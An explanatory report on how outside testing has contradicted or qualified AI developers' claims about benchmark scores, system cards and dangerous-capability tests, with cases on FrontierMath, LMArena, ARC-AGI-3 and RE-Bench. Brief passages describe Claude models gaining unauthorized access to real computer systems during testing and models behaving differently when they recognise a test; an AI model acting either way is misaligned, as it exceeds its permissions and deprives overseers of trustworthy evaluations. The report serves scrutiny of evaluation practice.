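# When outside analysis contradicts what AI developers say about their models

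## What is a developer claim, and what counts as contradicting it?

Companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, publish many claims about what their models can do, how often they make mistakes and how much danger they pose. Buyers use these claims to choose products, and governments use them to decide what to regulate. The developers run most of the underlying tests themselves. When outsiders have rerun those tests or examined the evidence, some claims have turned out to be wrong, and others have turned out to mean less than they seemed to.

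A *developer claim* is a published statement by a model's maker about what the model does, does not do or cannot do. An *outside analyst* is a person or organization, not employed by the developer, that tests the model or examines the evidence for a claim.

### Where claims appear

The most widely read claims come in launch posts. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it said the model had "near-human levels of comprehension and fluency" and compared its scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 on multiple benchmarks. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. One in the post, MMLU, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Lawrence Chan examined this post and several like it, and concluded that the specific benchmark figures in such posts are almost always correct but the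 headlines often mislead.

A *system card* is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety findings. It gives the public evidence for safety claims and lets third parties scrutinize the methods, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). System cards began as short factual labels, but the one for Claude 4 is 124 pages long. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) compares eight release documents from four developers and argues that they now serve as public arguments for releasing the model, though they are rarely called that.

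A *risk report* is a developer's written case, covering one or more models, that the risk of catastrophic harm is at a stated level. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, for instance, put the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage at "very low, but not completely negligible". This is a judgement that Anthropic's staff reached from many tests and a good deal of reasoning, not the result of any single test.

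Advertising claims are more direct. Workado, which sells a tool for detecting AI-written text, promised 98 percent accuracy. Pieces Technologies, which sells AI software for clinical use, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is an output that is false or misleading.

Developers also make claims in letters to lawmakers. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, which its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes as cases where Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during testing. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, sent the company questions. In its reply, Anthropic said that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the behavior. (A *safeguard* is a measure around a model, such as a filter or monitor, meant to prevent harmful use or conduct.) The company's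 statement counts as a developer claim just as a benchmark score does, even though it reached the public in a letter.

### Who checks them

Academic researchers mostly test publicly released models. Specialist groups often get access before release. METR, a research nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, tests some models before release by arrangement with the developer and others afterwards without the developer's involvement. It accepts free access and usage credit from the companies but no payment for this work, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Epoch AI, another research group, runs benchmarks on released models. A few outside analysts are *embedded evaluators*, who have continuing access inside a company similar to an employee's. Such access usually comes with terms, which may allow *redaction*, the removal of material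 from a published document at the developer's request.

Governments have their own testers. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) lists the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart among the bodies that had early access. Nine countries and the European Union now coordinate such work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), sets out what they should record. Legislatures have auditors too. The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) reports covert tests in which common AI platforms helped to create viable attack plans. Regulators and state attorneys general usually come in after a product is on sale, and they can compel a company to hand over its evidence.

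Analysts outside the company can still have a stake in the result or be poorly informed. *Audit Cards* (2025), an analysis of existing evaluation reports, found that most left out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and type of access. When an outside result contradicts a developer's claim, both need checking.

### Taking one claim apart

Suppose a developer announces that its new model fabricates sources in under 1% of answers. Nobody can test this claim until someone specifies how the rate was measured, even though the claim sounds exact. *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims* calls it "a sentence with the laboratory removed".

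In a developer's claim, "the model" can refer to more than one version. Developers keep training models during testing, and they replace the model behind a product name after launch. A *checkpoint* is one saved version, and the one tested may differ from the one released. METR mainly tested earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini than customers received. OpenAI warns in its system card for those models that its comparison figures for an older model, o1, come from the latest version and may not match those it published at o1's launch. Even a single checkpoint can behave differently depending on which company hosts it, because some providers compress the model or reduce how much text it can take in. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore tells testers to record the provider as well as the version.

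A result also depends on the *harness*, the software around a model in a test: its prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits. For fabricated sources, it obviously matters whether the model could search the web, since a model that looks papers up will presumably invent fewer of them than one citing from memory. Smaller choices, such as the wording of a prompt, matter too. In the launch post for GPT-4o, OpenAI reported 88.7% on MMLU using a prompt that had the model reason step by step, alongside scores that other models had earned without such a prompt. Chan notes that GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the same conditions as the others. The difference of 1.5 points looks small on MMLU, but it is larger than the entire rate in the invented claim. Choices like these are part of *elicitation*, the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can in a test.

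The choice of tasks can change the number much more. OpenAI measured o3's hallucination rate at 51% on SimpleQA, a set of four thousand short factual questions, and at 33% on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. For o1, the rates were 44% and 16%. Neither model has a single hallucination rate. Similarly, a model might fabricate almost nothing when asked about famous textbooks but a great deal when asked about last year's court decisions.

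The scoring rule has to define a fabricated source. A paper that does not exist surely counts, and a real paper might count if it is cited with the wrong authors or does not support the sentence it follows. The rule also has to specify the denominator. If the model gives 1,000 answers, of which 400 cite sources and 9 contain an invented source, the rate is 0.9% of all answers but 2.25% of those that cite sources. Only the first figure fits the advertisement. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between models. On PersonQA, o3 was more accurate than o1 (59% against 47%) but hallucinated twice as often, which OpenAI attributes to o3 making more claims overall. If another AI model does the grading, the International Network advises checking its grades against human judgements on a representative sample.

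The result also depends on the number of runs, meaning both how many questions the tester asks and how many times they ask each one. Models give varying answers to the same question, even at the settings meant to remove randomness. If the test has only 100 answers, "under 1%" can only mean zero. Published figures sometimes rest on fewer. For example, o4-mini's score of 0.93 for refusing to produce extremist propaganda comes from 30 prompts, of which it correctly refused 28. How the tester combines repeated attempts matters too. According to Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. Similarly, if a tester asks each question ten times, the share of answers containing a fabricated source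 will be lower than the share of questions with at least one such answer.

With all of that fixed, the developer can report that this checkpoint, in this harness, on these questions, under this rule, over this many runs, fabricated sources in 0.9% of answers. The reader wants a conclusion, such as "I can rely on its citations". The inference from the result to that conclusion is part of the claim, and the part developers most often leave out. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. A score of 82% does not establish that the agent has 82% of the ability the benchmark was designed to measure, because nobody has assessed how the score converts into ability. In such cases, the paper recommends stating that the conversion is unassessed rather than inventing a number for it.

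The inference is also weakened by *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. A model that takes more care over its footnotes when it seems to be under test would pass but give its users worse footnotes. Safety claims depend on a longer chain of inference. Samadi traces it from a score to a capability, a way someone could use that capability to do harm, a threshold, safeguards and a release decision, with uncertainty at every step. Stein-Perlman's main complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic was that they published results, often strong ones, but usually did not explain why those results indicated safety.

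Few published results include enough detail for this kind of analysis. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models and checked for the minimum information needed to rerun each test. In 96.5% of cases, at least one item was missing. The US standards agency NIST acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation were "only beginning to emerge".

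### Four verdicts

Outside evidence can count against a claim in stronger or weaker ways, and press coverage tends to treat them as the same. This report uses four verdicts to distinguish them.

A claim is *refuted* when an analyst has matched the conditions that the developer stated, or conditions that the claim plainly covers, and the result is incompatible with it. If the same checkpoint, in the same harness and under the same scoring rule, fabricates sources in 6% of several thousand answers to the same questions, the claim of under 1% is false. Absolute claims are easier to refute. Had the developer written that the model never fabricates sources, one authentic transcript would do. (A *transcript* is the full record of a model's inputs, outputs and actions in one run.)

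A claim is *not reproduced* when an analyst tried to get the developer's result and got a different one, but the two tests differed, or may have differed, in a way that could account for the gap. Most disputes over scores belong in this category because so many test conditions go unpublished. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which more than one organization had reported the same measurement of the same model. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. In each of these groups, a score may be wrong, or all the scores may be right for slightly different tests.

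A claim is *true only in a narrower setting* than readers would assume when it holds under the conditions the developer tested but fails in the wider range of uses its wording suggests. For example, Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that independent testing on general-purpose text had found 53 percent accuracy. Random guessing would score about 50 percent on an even mix of human and machine text. The FTC also alleged that the underlying model had been trained or tuned to classify only academic writing, so if the 98 percent figure held anywhere, it was presumably there. Reaching this verdict requires judging what an ordinary reader would assume. A footnote stating the limits counts in the developer's favor, but it hardly settles the matter if the headline leaves readers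 believing that the claim applies more widely.

Finally, the *evidence may not support* the claim, though the claim may still be true. In an example from Stein-Perlman, Meta concluded from its own tests that one of its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. In his view, the model still lacked dangerous abilities, so Meta's conclusion was right but its argument for it was worthless. A claim can also lack support because the developer withholds the evidence. Casar (2026) called Anthropic's assurance about its safeguards "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" as long as the company withheld the logs. He did not show that the assurance was false, which this objection does not require.

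American consumer law makes similar distinctions. According to the Federal Register's (2025) summary, the complaint against Workado alleged that the company's accuracy claim was false or misleading, or that the company could not substantiate it at the time. On the last ground, a company that made a claim without evidence would still be at fault if the claim turned out to be true.

### False claims and dishonest ones

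All four verdicts are about the claim and its evidence, not what anyone at the company believed. A developer can honestly publish a false claim because of a bug in the grading software or a mix-up between checkpoints. It can also be dishonest while saying something literally true, if it chose the words to leave a false impression. To show dishonesty, an analyst needs evidence of what the developer knew when it published the claim, such as internal messages or earlier test results. Rerunning a benchmark will not provide that evidence.

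Chan criticizes the companies in his essay, but he cautions that exaggerated claims need not come from deliberate deception, because a model's performance is hard to know. In his example, Anthropic's Claude 3 announcement compared Opus with the scores OpenAI had published for GPT-4 a year earlier. A newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, was already on sale and beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks both had taken. Anthropic had used public figures and added a footnote about higher reported scores. Chan did not think this unreasonable, and from his own use of the models he thought Opus was probably slightly better anyway.

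A legal settlement does not prove bad faith either. Pieces Technologies settled with the attorney general of Texas in 2024. Healthcare IT News' *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* reports that the company must either publicly disclose what its advertised hallucination rate means and how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor to assess the product. The company denied any wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated the rate accurately. The settlement did not establish whether the figure was correct.

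### Why the known cases give no error rate

We know of a contradicted claim only because somebody chose to check it, had the access to do so, and thought the result worth publishing. Each of these steps selects for claims that turn out to be wrong. Analysts choose claims that look surprising or are very important, and a finding that the developer's number was about right makes an uninteresting paper and gets no news coverage.

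Suppose developers make 200 claims in a year. Outside analysts check 20 of them and find that 6 fail. They publish all 6 failures but only 2 of the 14 confirmations. Someone who reads everything published will see 8 checks and 6 failures, a failure rate of 75%. The rate among the 20 claims checked was 30%, and the rate among all 200 could be nearly anything, because the analysts did not choose the 20 at random.

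Reuel and colleagues examined nearly 50,000 pairings of a model with a benchmark and found that 98.2% had results from only one party, either the developer or an outsider, so there was nothing to compare. Where comparison was possible, the rate of disagreement depended heavily on what they counted. The gap was above the threshold in 7.2% of the pairings with more than one reporting party, but in 51.9% of the groups of matching measurements from different organizations. The same study could therefore be cited to call developers' claims mostly sound or mostly unsound. The missing comparisons don't help the developers' defenders either, because a claim that nobody has checked has not been shown to hold up.

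## Why do outside testers get different benchmark scores?

When a developer and an outside tester publish different scores for the same model, they have usually run different tests. In the best-known dispute, over OpenAI's o3 and its score on a mathematics benchmark, the checkpoint, computing budget, harness and problems probably all differed.

### o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, each with a definite answer that a program can check. Epoch AI built it with professional mathematicians in 2024. A single problem can take an expert hours or days, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). On December 20, 2024, OpenAI previewed its unreleased model o3. Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, told viewers that every model then on the market scored below 2% on FrontierMath, while o3 scored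 over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question.

OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch tested that version and reported on April 18, 2025 that it solved about 10% of the problems. In *OpenAI's o3*, Crouse (2025) compared this figure with the one from December and took the gap as a reason to scrutinize AI benchmarks.

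Extra compute can produce a gap of this size without any change to the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model always solves 4 problems in a set of 100, solves another 21 in about 30% of attempts, and never solves the rest. A tester who runs it once will see about 10 correct answers. If the model instead attempts every problem 200 times and submits its most common answer to each, it will score about 25%, because wrong answers to the 21 uncertain problems will usually be scattered over many values, leaving the right answer as the most common. OpenAI did not explain the December run in enough detail for outsiders to know whether the company used a method like this.

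The problems may also have differed. Epoch thought OpenAI's figure might come from the November 2024 version of the benchmark, which had 180 problems, whereas Epoch tested 290. If the larger set contains the earlier one, a model that solved a quarter of the original 180 problems (45) and none of the 110 additions would still score 15.5%. The choice of problems could therefore explain part of the gap, but not all of it. Epoch also suggested that OpenAI might have used more compute or a stronger harness.

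Scores can also differ because the released model is not the version the developer tested. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning benchmarks called ARC-AGI, had tested the December version of o3. In April it reported that the released o3 was a different model, which OpenAI had tuned for chat and product use, and that every compute setting OpenAI offered was lower than the ones ARC Prize had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI likewise said that the company had optimized the released version for speed and real-world use, and that this might change benchmark results. Nobody outside OpenAI can determine how much each change affected the scores, because the company never released the December version.

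OpenAI's December chart already included a lower figure for o3, at about the level Epoch later measured, and Chen had stated the compute condition aloud. Both facts count in the company's favor. Under the previous section's verdicts, the 25% figure is *not reproduced*. Epoch tested a different model with different settings, so it could not have refuted the claim. But a customer who bought o3 remembering that it "solves a quarter of FrontierMath" got a model that solved a tenth of it.

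A similar gap had appeared a few months earlier with o3-mini, a smaller model. OpenAI reported that it solved over 32% of FrontierMath when prompted to use a Python tool, which let it write and run code. Epoch measured 11%. OpenAI's launch post also gave a score of 9.2% without the tool, so the gap between OpenAI's own two scores was larger than the gap between its higher score and Epoch's. This result is also *not reproduced*, and the harness is the most likely reason.

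### OpenAI's stake in the benchmark

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI did not mention this when it announced the benchmark in November 2024, because its contract required OpenAI's permission first. It received permission shortly before the o3 preview and then disclosed the partnership, but it did not disclose the terms until January 2025, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions of all but 50. For those 50, the *holdout set*, OpenAI would receive only the statements. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was the sponsor. The contract had not prevented Epoch AI from telling them, and Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more transparent.

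OpenAI already had many of the problems and solutions in a math benchmark when it announced o3's score on it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A verbal agreement prohibited the company from training its models on them.

A developer with access to a benchmark's problems can benefit from them without training on them. If it has ten checkpoints and several harnesses, it can run every combination on the problems and keep the one that scores best. Part of that score will come from luck, and part from how well the combination happens to suit these particular problems. An agreement about training does not cover this kind of selection.

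Epoch's low result is some evidence against the worst suspicion, that o3 had memorized the solutions. OpenAI held the solutions to most of the 290 problems in Epoch's April test, and a model that had memorized them would not have failed nine problems out of ten. This evidence applies only to the released o3, because the December checkpoint was a different model. The holdout set could not have settled the matter in December, because Epoch was still finalizing it a month later. It also has only 50 problems. A model scoring 10% would solve 5 of them, so comparing its scores on the holdout and the rest would reveal only a large advantage.

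The ownership terms also limit who can check a FrontierMath score. Epoch may test any model and publish what it finds, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. A third group that doubted both OpenAI's figure and Epoch's could not rerun the test without OpenAI's agreement.

### When the tested model is not the released one

The o3 case mixed several changes together. In two others, the main problem was the version.

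OpenAI published a system card for o1 when it released the full model in December 2024. Readers soon noticed that o1 did worse on several tests than o1-preview, the early version it was replacing. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon explained that the company had run some of these tests on an earlier checkpoint, which did not follow instructions as well. The released o1, roon said, was better than the preview "in every meaningful way". The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, replied that this explanation made the problem worse. The tests were supposed to establish, before release, that o1 was not dangerously capable. If the released model was substantially better than the one tested, the card had understated what it could do. thezvi sent OpenAI a draft and asked which results applied to the released model, but had received no substantive answer two days later.

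A later edition of the card specified which version of the model each test was run on. OpenAI ran the standard tests of refusals and jailbreaks on the released version, so thezvi's suspicion that almost nothing in the card was about the real o1 was overstated. The tests for dangerous capabilities and the external red teaming (attempts by outsiders to provoke harmful behavior) used a near-final checkpoint. OpenAI judged that those results still applied because the later changes were small improvements in following instructions and formats.

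That reasoning is weaker than it sounds, because a model that misreads its instructions will fail many multi-step tasks it has the skill to complete. Better instruction following can therefore raise a score a lot. roon also gave poor instruction following as a reason for the low scores. The card rated o1 as low risk for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously. Those ratings may well have been right, but the evidence did not support them for the released model.

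The score Meta announced for Llama 4 Maverick came from a different version of the model than the one people could download, and that version ranked much higher. When Meta released Maverick in April 2025, it announced a score of 1417 on LMArena, which put the model in second place. LMArena is a website where people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. It turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", and the small print of a chart said that Meta had optimized it for conversation. When LMArena added the downloadable version to the ranking, it placed around 32nd.

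LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customized model. Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants, and it denied training on test sets or artificially boosting its scores. But Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the benchmark results. His admission is evidence about Meta's intent, although it may not be first-hand, because he worked in a separate research division from the team that built Llama 4.

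Meta's claim was *true only in a narrower setting*. The score was real, and Meta named the version that earned it, but no customer could use that version.

A company that tests many variants of a model and publishes only the best score will also get an inflated result, even if all the variants are equally good. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested on LMArena before the Llama 4 launch. If 27 identical models each received a rating off by about 10 points in either direction, only because of who happened to vote, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Real variants also differ in style, so choosing the best raises the score by more than that, partly because voters really do prefer it. LMArena disputed parts of the paper and said that any company was free to submit more models for testing. That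 answers a complaint about unfair treatment, but publishing only the best of many scores still inflates the result.

### One model, two scores: ARC-AGI-3

By late 2026, the disputed FrontierMath scores were out of date. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September launch post for the model of that name, gives a score of 97.6% on Tier 4, a harder set of problems that Epoch added later. The argument has moved to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple turn-based games. The model sees a grid of colored cells and a list of legal actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with first-time human players.

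In July 2026 OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This puzzled OpenAI's researchers because the model had solved open problems in mathematics, so they looked at how the official harness handled its memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion of old messages with *compaction*, in which the model summarizes the earlier part of a long conversation and then continues. With these changes, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output shrank to about a sixth of what it had been.

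With a more elaborate harness, Sol scored 95.35% on the same public games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The harness had Sol write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened next, and use it to plan moves. Part of the score comes from reruns. When a game scored below 80, the researchers ran it again at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which can only raise the average. Even so, Sol had now scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same games.

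In response to OpenAI, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rejected harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reads this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

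When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it both ways. The standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" uses OpenAI's own memory features, the two settings from July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before acting:

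| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness (nearest $1,000) | Cost, provider adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
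| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

This is a much cleaner comparison than the one for o3, because the same organization tested the same model on the same hidden games and changed the harness. Extra spending cannot explain the gap, since the adapter was cheaper at every level. Reasoning effort made a great deal of difference with the standard harness but hardly any with the adapter. Even with the standard harness, more effort didn't always help, as "none" did twice as well as "low". TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort beat Astra with the standard harness and maximum effort by 34 points.

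Differences of a few points between rows mean little, because ARC Prize's testing policy is to run each test once and not to average. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, which every Astra run exceeded.

### Did the 62.7% contradict OpenAI?

OpenAI's launch post claimed that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had used its own harness. ARC Prize obtained the same score, so there is no contradiction on the score itself and none of the four verdicts applies. The 62.7% figure does not prove that OpenAI inflated its result.

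The launch table puts Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Both older scores came from the standard harness. The footnote is attached only to Astra's score and omits the fact that the other models ran under different conditions. TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the 99.9% and the 7.8% side by side without the caveat.

On the standard harness, Sol scores 7.8% and Astra scores 62.7%, an improvement of 55 points. With OpenAI's settings, the closest available comparison is 38.3% for Sol and 99.9% for Astra, an improvement of 62 points, although Sol's score comes from the public games and Astra's from the hidden ones. The launch table implies an improvement of 92 points. Astra is far better than Sol by any of these measures, but the evidence does not support an improvement as large as the one in the table. OpenAI knew how much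 the settings mattered, because it had published a post about them five weeks earlier.

### Which harness is right?

The argument for the standard harness is that it measures the model rather than the engineers' work. If each company brings its own software, a higher score may only mean that one of them has built a better memory system. Such scores can be badly misleading. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a Duke University test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize also believes that a truly general intelligence should cope with a minimal interface, and that using the same one for every company makes the comparison fair.

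OpenAI argues that deleting a model's reasoning after every move also distorts the result. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and they run that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, so a score without that reasoning doesn't reflect how people use the models. The human comparison arguably supports this, because the people who set the baseline for ARC-AGI-3 remembered what they had just been thinking. The Duke result does not apply to the adapter, which contains nothing about the games. OpenAI's two settings are ordinary features of its service for programmers, and Astra used them on games it had not seen.

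However, the adapter carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read, so the testers know less about how the model reached its answers. Each company's adapter also works differently, which Chollet calls "a potential parity issue".

The adapter's figure seems more relevant to someone who is deciding what to build with Astra and will use those settings. The standard figure is better for comparing how capable different companies' underlying models are, though a harness that suits one company's training methods can still unintentionally favor that company. The two figures should appear together. ARC Prize now publishes both and has promised to label them.

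The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, with the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2%, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%. With an adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably also with an adapter. On these scores, OpenAI's model ranks first, and Google's is almost level with Anthropic's instead of more than 30 points behind. *Results* lists GPT-5.6's 7.78% in the same column as these scores, so readers have to check which harness produced each number before using the column to measure progress.

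### Scores that moved on launch day

Developers make these choices right up to publication. Forlini compared archived copies of the Astra launch post and found that OpenAI had changed several figures within hours. The score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. A later version of the post restored 87.8%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of "a few percentage points" depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Noise of that size does not explain a drop of nearly ten points, although on a set of about 50 problems that is a difference of only five problems.

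Another change shows how extra compute can raise a published score without readers knowing. On a test of hacking skill that OpenAI built from recent software flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol's reported score rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said the higher score came from a level of reasoning it does not sell, and later restored the lower one. An outsider who tried to reproduce the 11.5% with the commercial product would presumably have failed, with no way to tell why. The higher score made Sol, the older model, look better, so it did not flatter the new one.

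The ARC-AGI-3 figure changed as well. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra 98.6%, the score ARC Prize recorded at maximum effort. The published figure is 99.9%, which ARC Prize recorded at high effort. OpenAI may simply have switched from the score at the top effort setting to the highest score across all six settings. According to a note under the tables in its post, scores are "the maximum at any effort". Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini about "benchmaxxing", in which companies rerun tests under different conditions to get the highest score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He said he was not surprised that the numbers changed, because the checkpoint, computing budget, harness and grading are all typically still changing in the last days before a launch.

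## Can a developer show that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

In the benchmark disputes, outsiders mostly suspected developers of publishing scores that were too high, but in tests for dangerous capabilities the worry is that scores are too low. A developer that wants to release a model may need to show that the model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon or do the work of a team of AI researchers, and a low score supports that case. Extra compute, repeated attempts and a well-built harness all tend to raise scores, so a company that puts little effort into testing will tend to get a lower score, which favors release, even if it doesn't cheat.

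Other safety claims depend on claims of this kind. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, is low. The first of the argument's eight numbered claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, checked the argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report.

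### Why a low score proves less than a high one

A model that does something once has shown that it can, but a failure shows only that the model failed in that test. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* lists some ordinary reasons for failure: the tester withheld a tool that the task needed, the model gave up early, or it put a correct answer in the wrong format. Users can fix all of these after release. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, but showing that it lacks a capability requires an upper bound.

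A model can have a dangerous capability and still fail every test by chance. If it succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, it has about a one in five chance of failing 30 times in a row (0.95 to the power of 30 is 0.21). A tester who sees 30 straight failures can therefore conclude, with the usual 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 straight failures. A user who tried the 5% model 50 times would have a 92% chance of at least one success. These figures assume a fixed harness, and no number of failed runs can show what the model would do with a better one.

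A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models a single attempt at AI research tasks, although Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten. A model that scores 15% with one attempt might have a 15% chance of solving each task, in which case it would solve about 80% of them within ten attempts. Or it might always solve the same 15% of tasks and never the others, in which case more attempts would add nothing. The single-attempt score doesn't show which is true. Google DeepMind's score rose almost fivefold when the company recalculated it with several attempts allowed. For research, allowing several attempts seems fairer, since a researcher can usually run several versions of an experiment and keep the best.

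Outsiders often can't tell how hard a developer tried to elicit a dangerous capability. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025, those for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found all three weak on detailing the elicitation conditions.

A developer also has to specify what score would count as dangerous, preferably before running the test. In 2025 OpenAI argued that its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities because they did not succeed sufficiently at professional-level hacking challenges. Stein-Perlman pointed out that OpenAI's Deep Research model had solved 70% of them without internet access, and that the company never specified what would be sufficient. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it wrote that scores on one biology benchmark had become too high for the test to rule anything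 out. For Claude 4 it dropped that caveat and reported that its models were below the threshold. Scores can still be persuasive if they are low enough. Stein-Perlman thought Google DeepMind's hacking results suggested that its models lacked dangerous abilities, even though the company had not stated its thresholds.

### 0.21 or 0.51 on RE-Bench

People often illustrate weak elicitation with RE-Bench, METR's suite of seven tasks in machine-learning research engineering. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Anthropic claimed to have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do "2-8 hour software engineering tasks", and a subset of RE-Bench was part of the evidence. Anthropic scored the model at 0.24 and its predecessor, informally called Sonnet 3.6, at 0.21. METR had previously scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51 on the same subset. The difference between METR's and Anthropic's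 scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

If METR's methods had raised the newer model's score by as much, it would have been about 0.54. This estimate relies on comparing the two figures for Sonnet 3.6, but Anthropic warned that its scores were "not directly comparable to METR's reported scores", without explaining why. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but allows that there might be a good reason for it. METR may have given the model more time or more attempts, or combined the results differently. Some of these differences would count as better elicitation, while others would only change what the score measures.

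Anthropic knew of an outside score more than twice its own for the same model and still offered its low scores as evidence that the capability was absent. Without an explanation of the difference, the evidence does not support the claim about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the example shows less than critics suggest, because it does not establish that elicitation alone accounts for the 0.30 gap or that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do eight-hour tasks.

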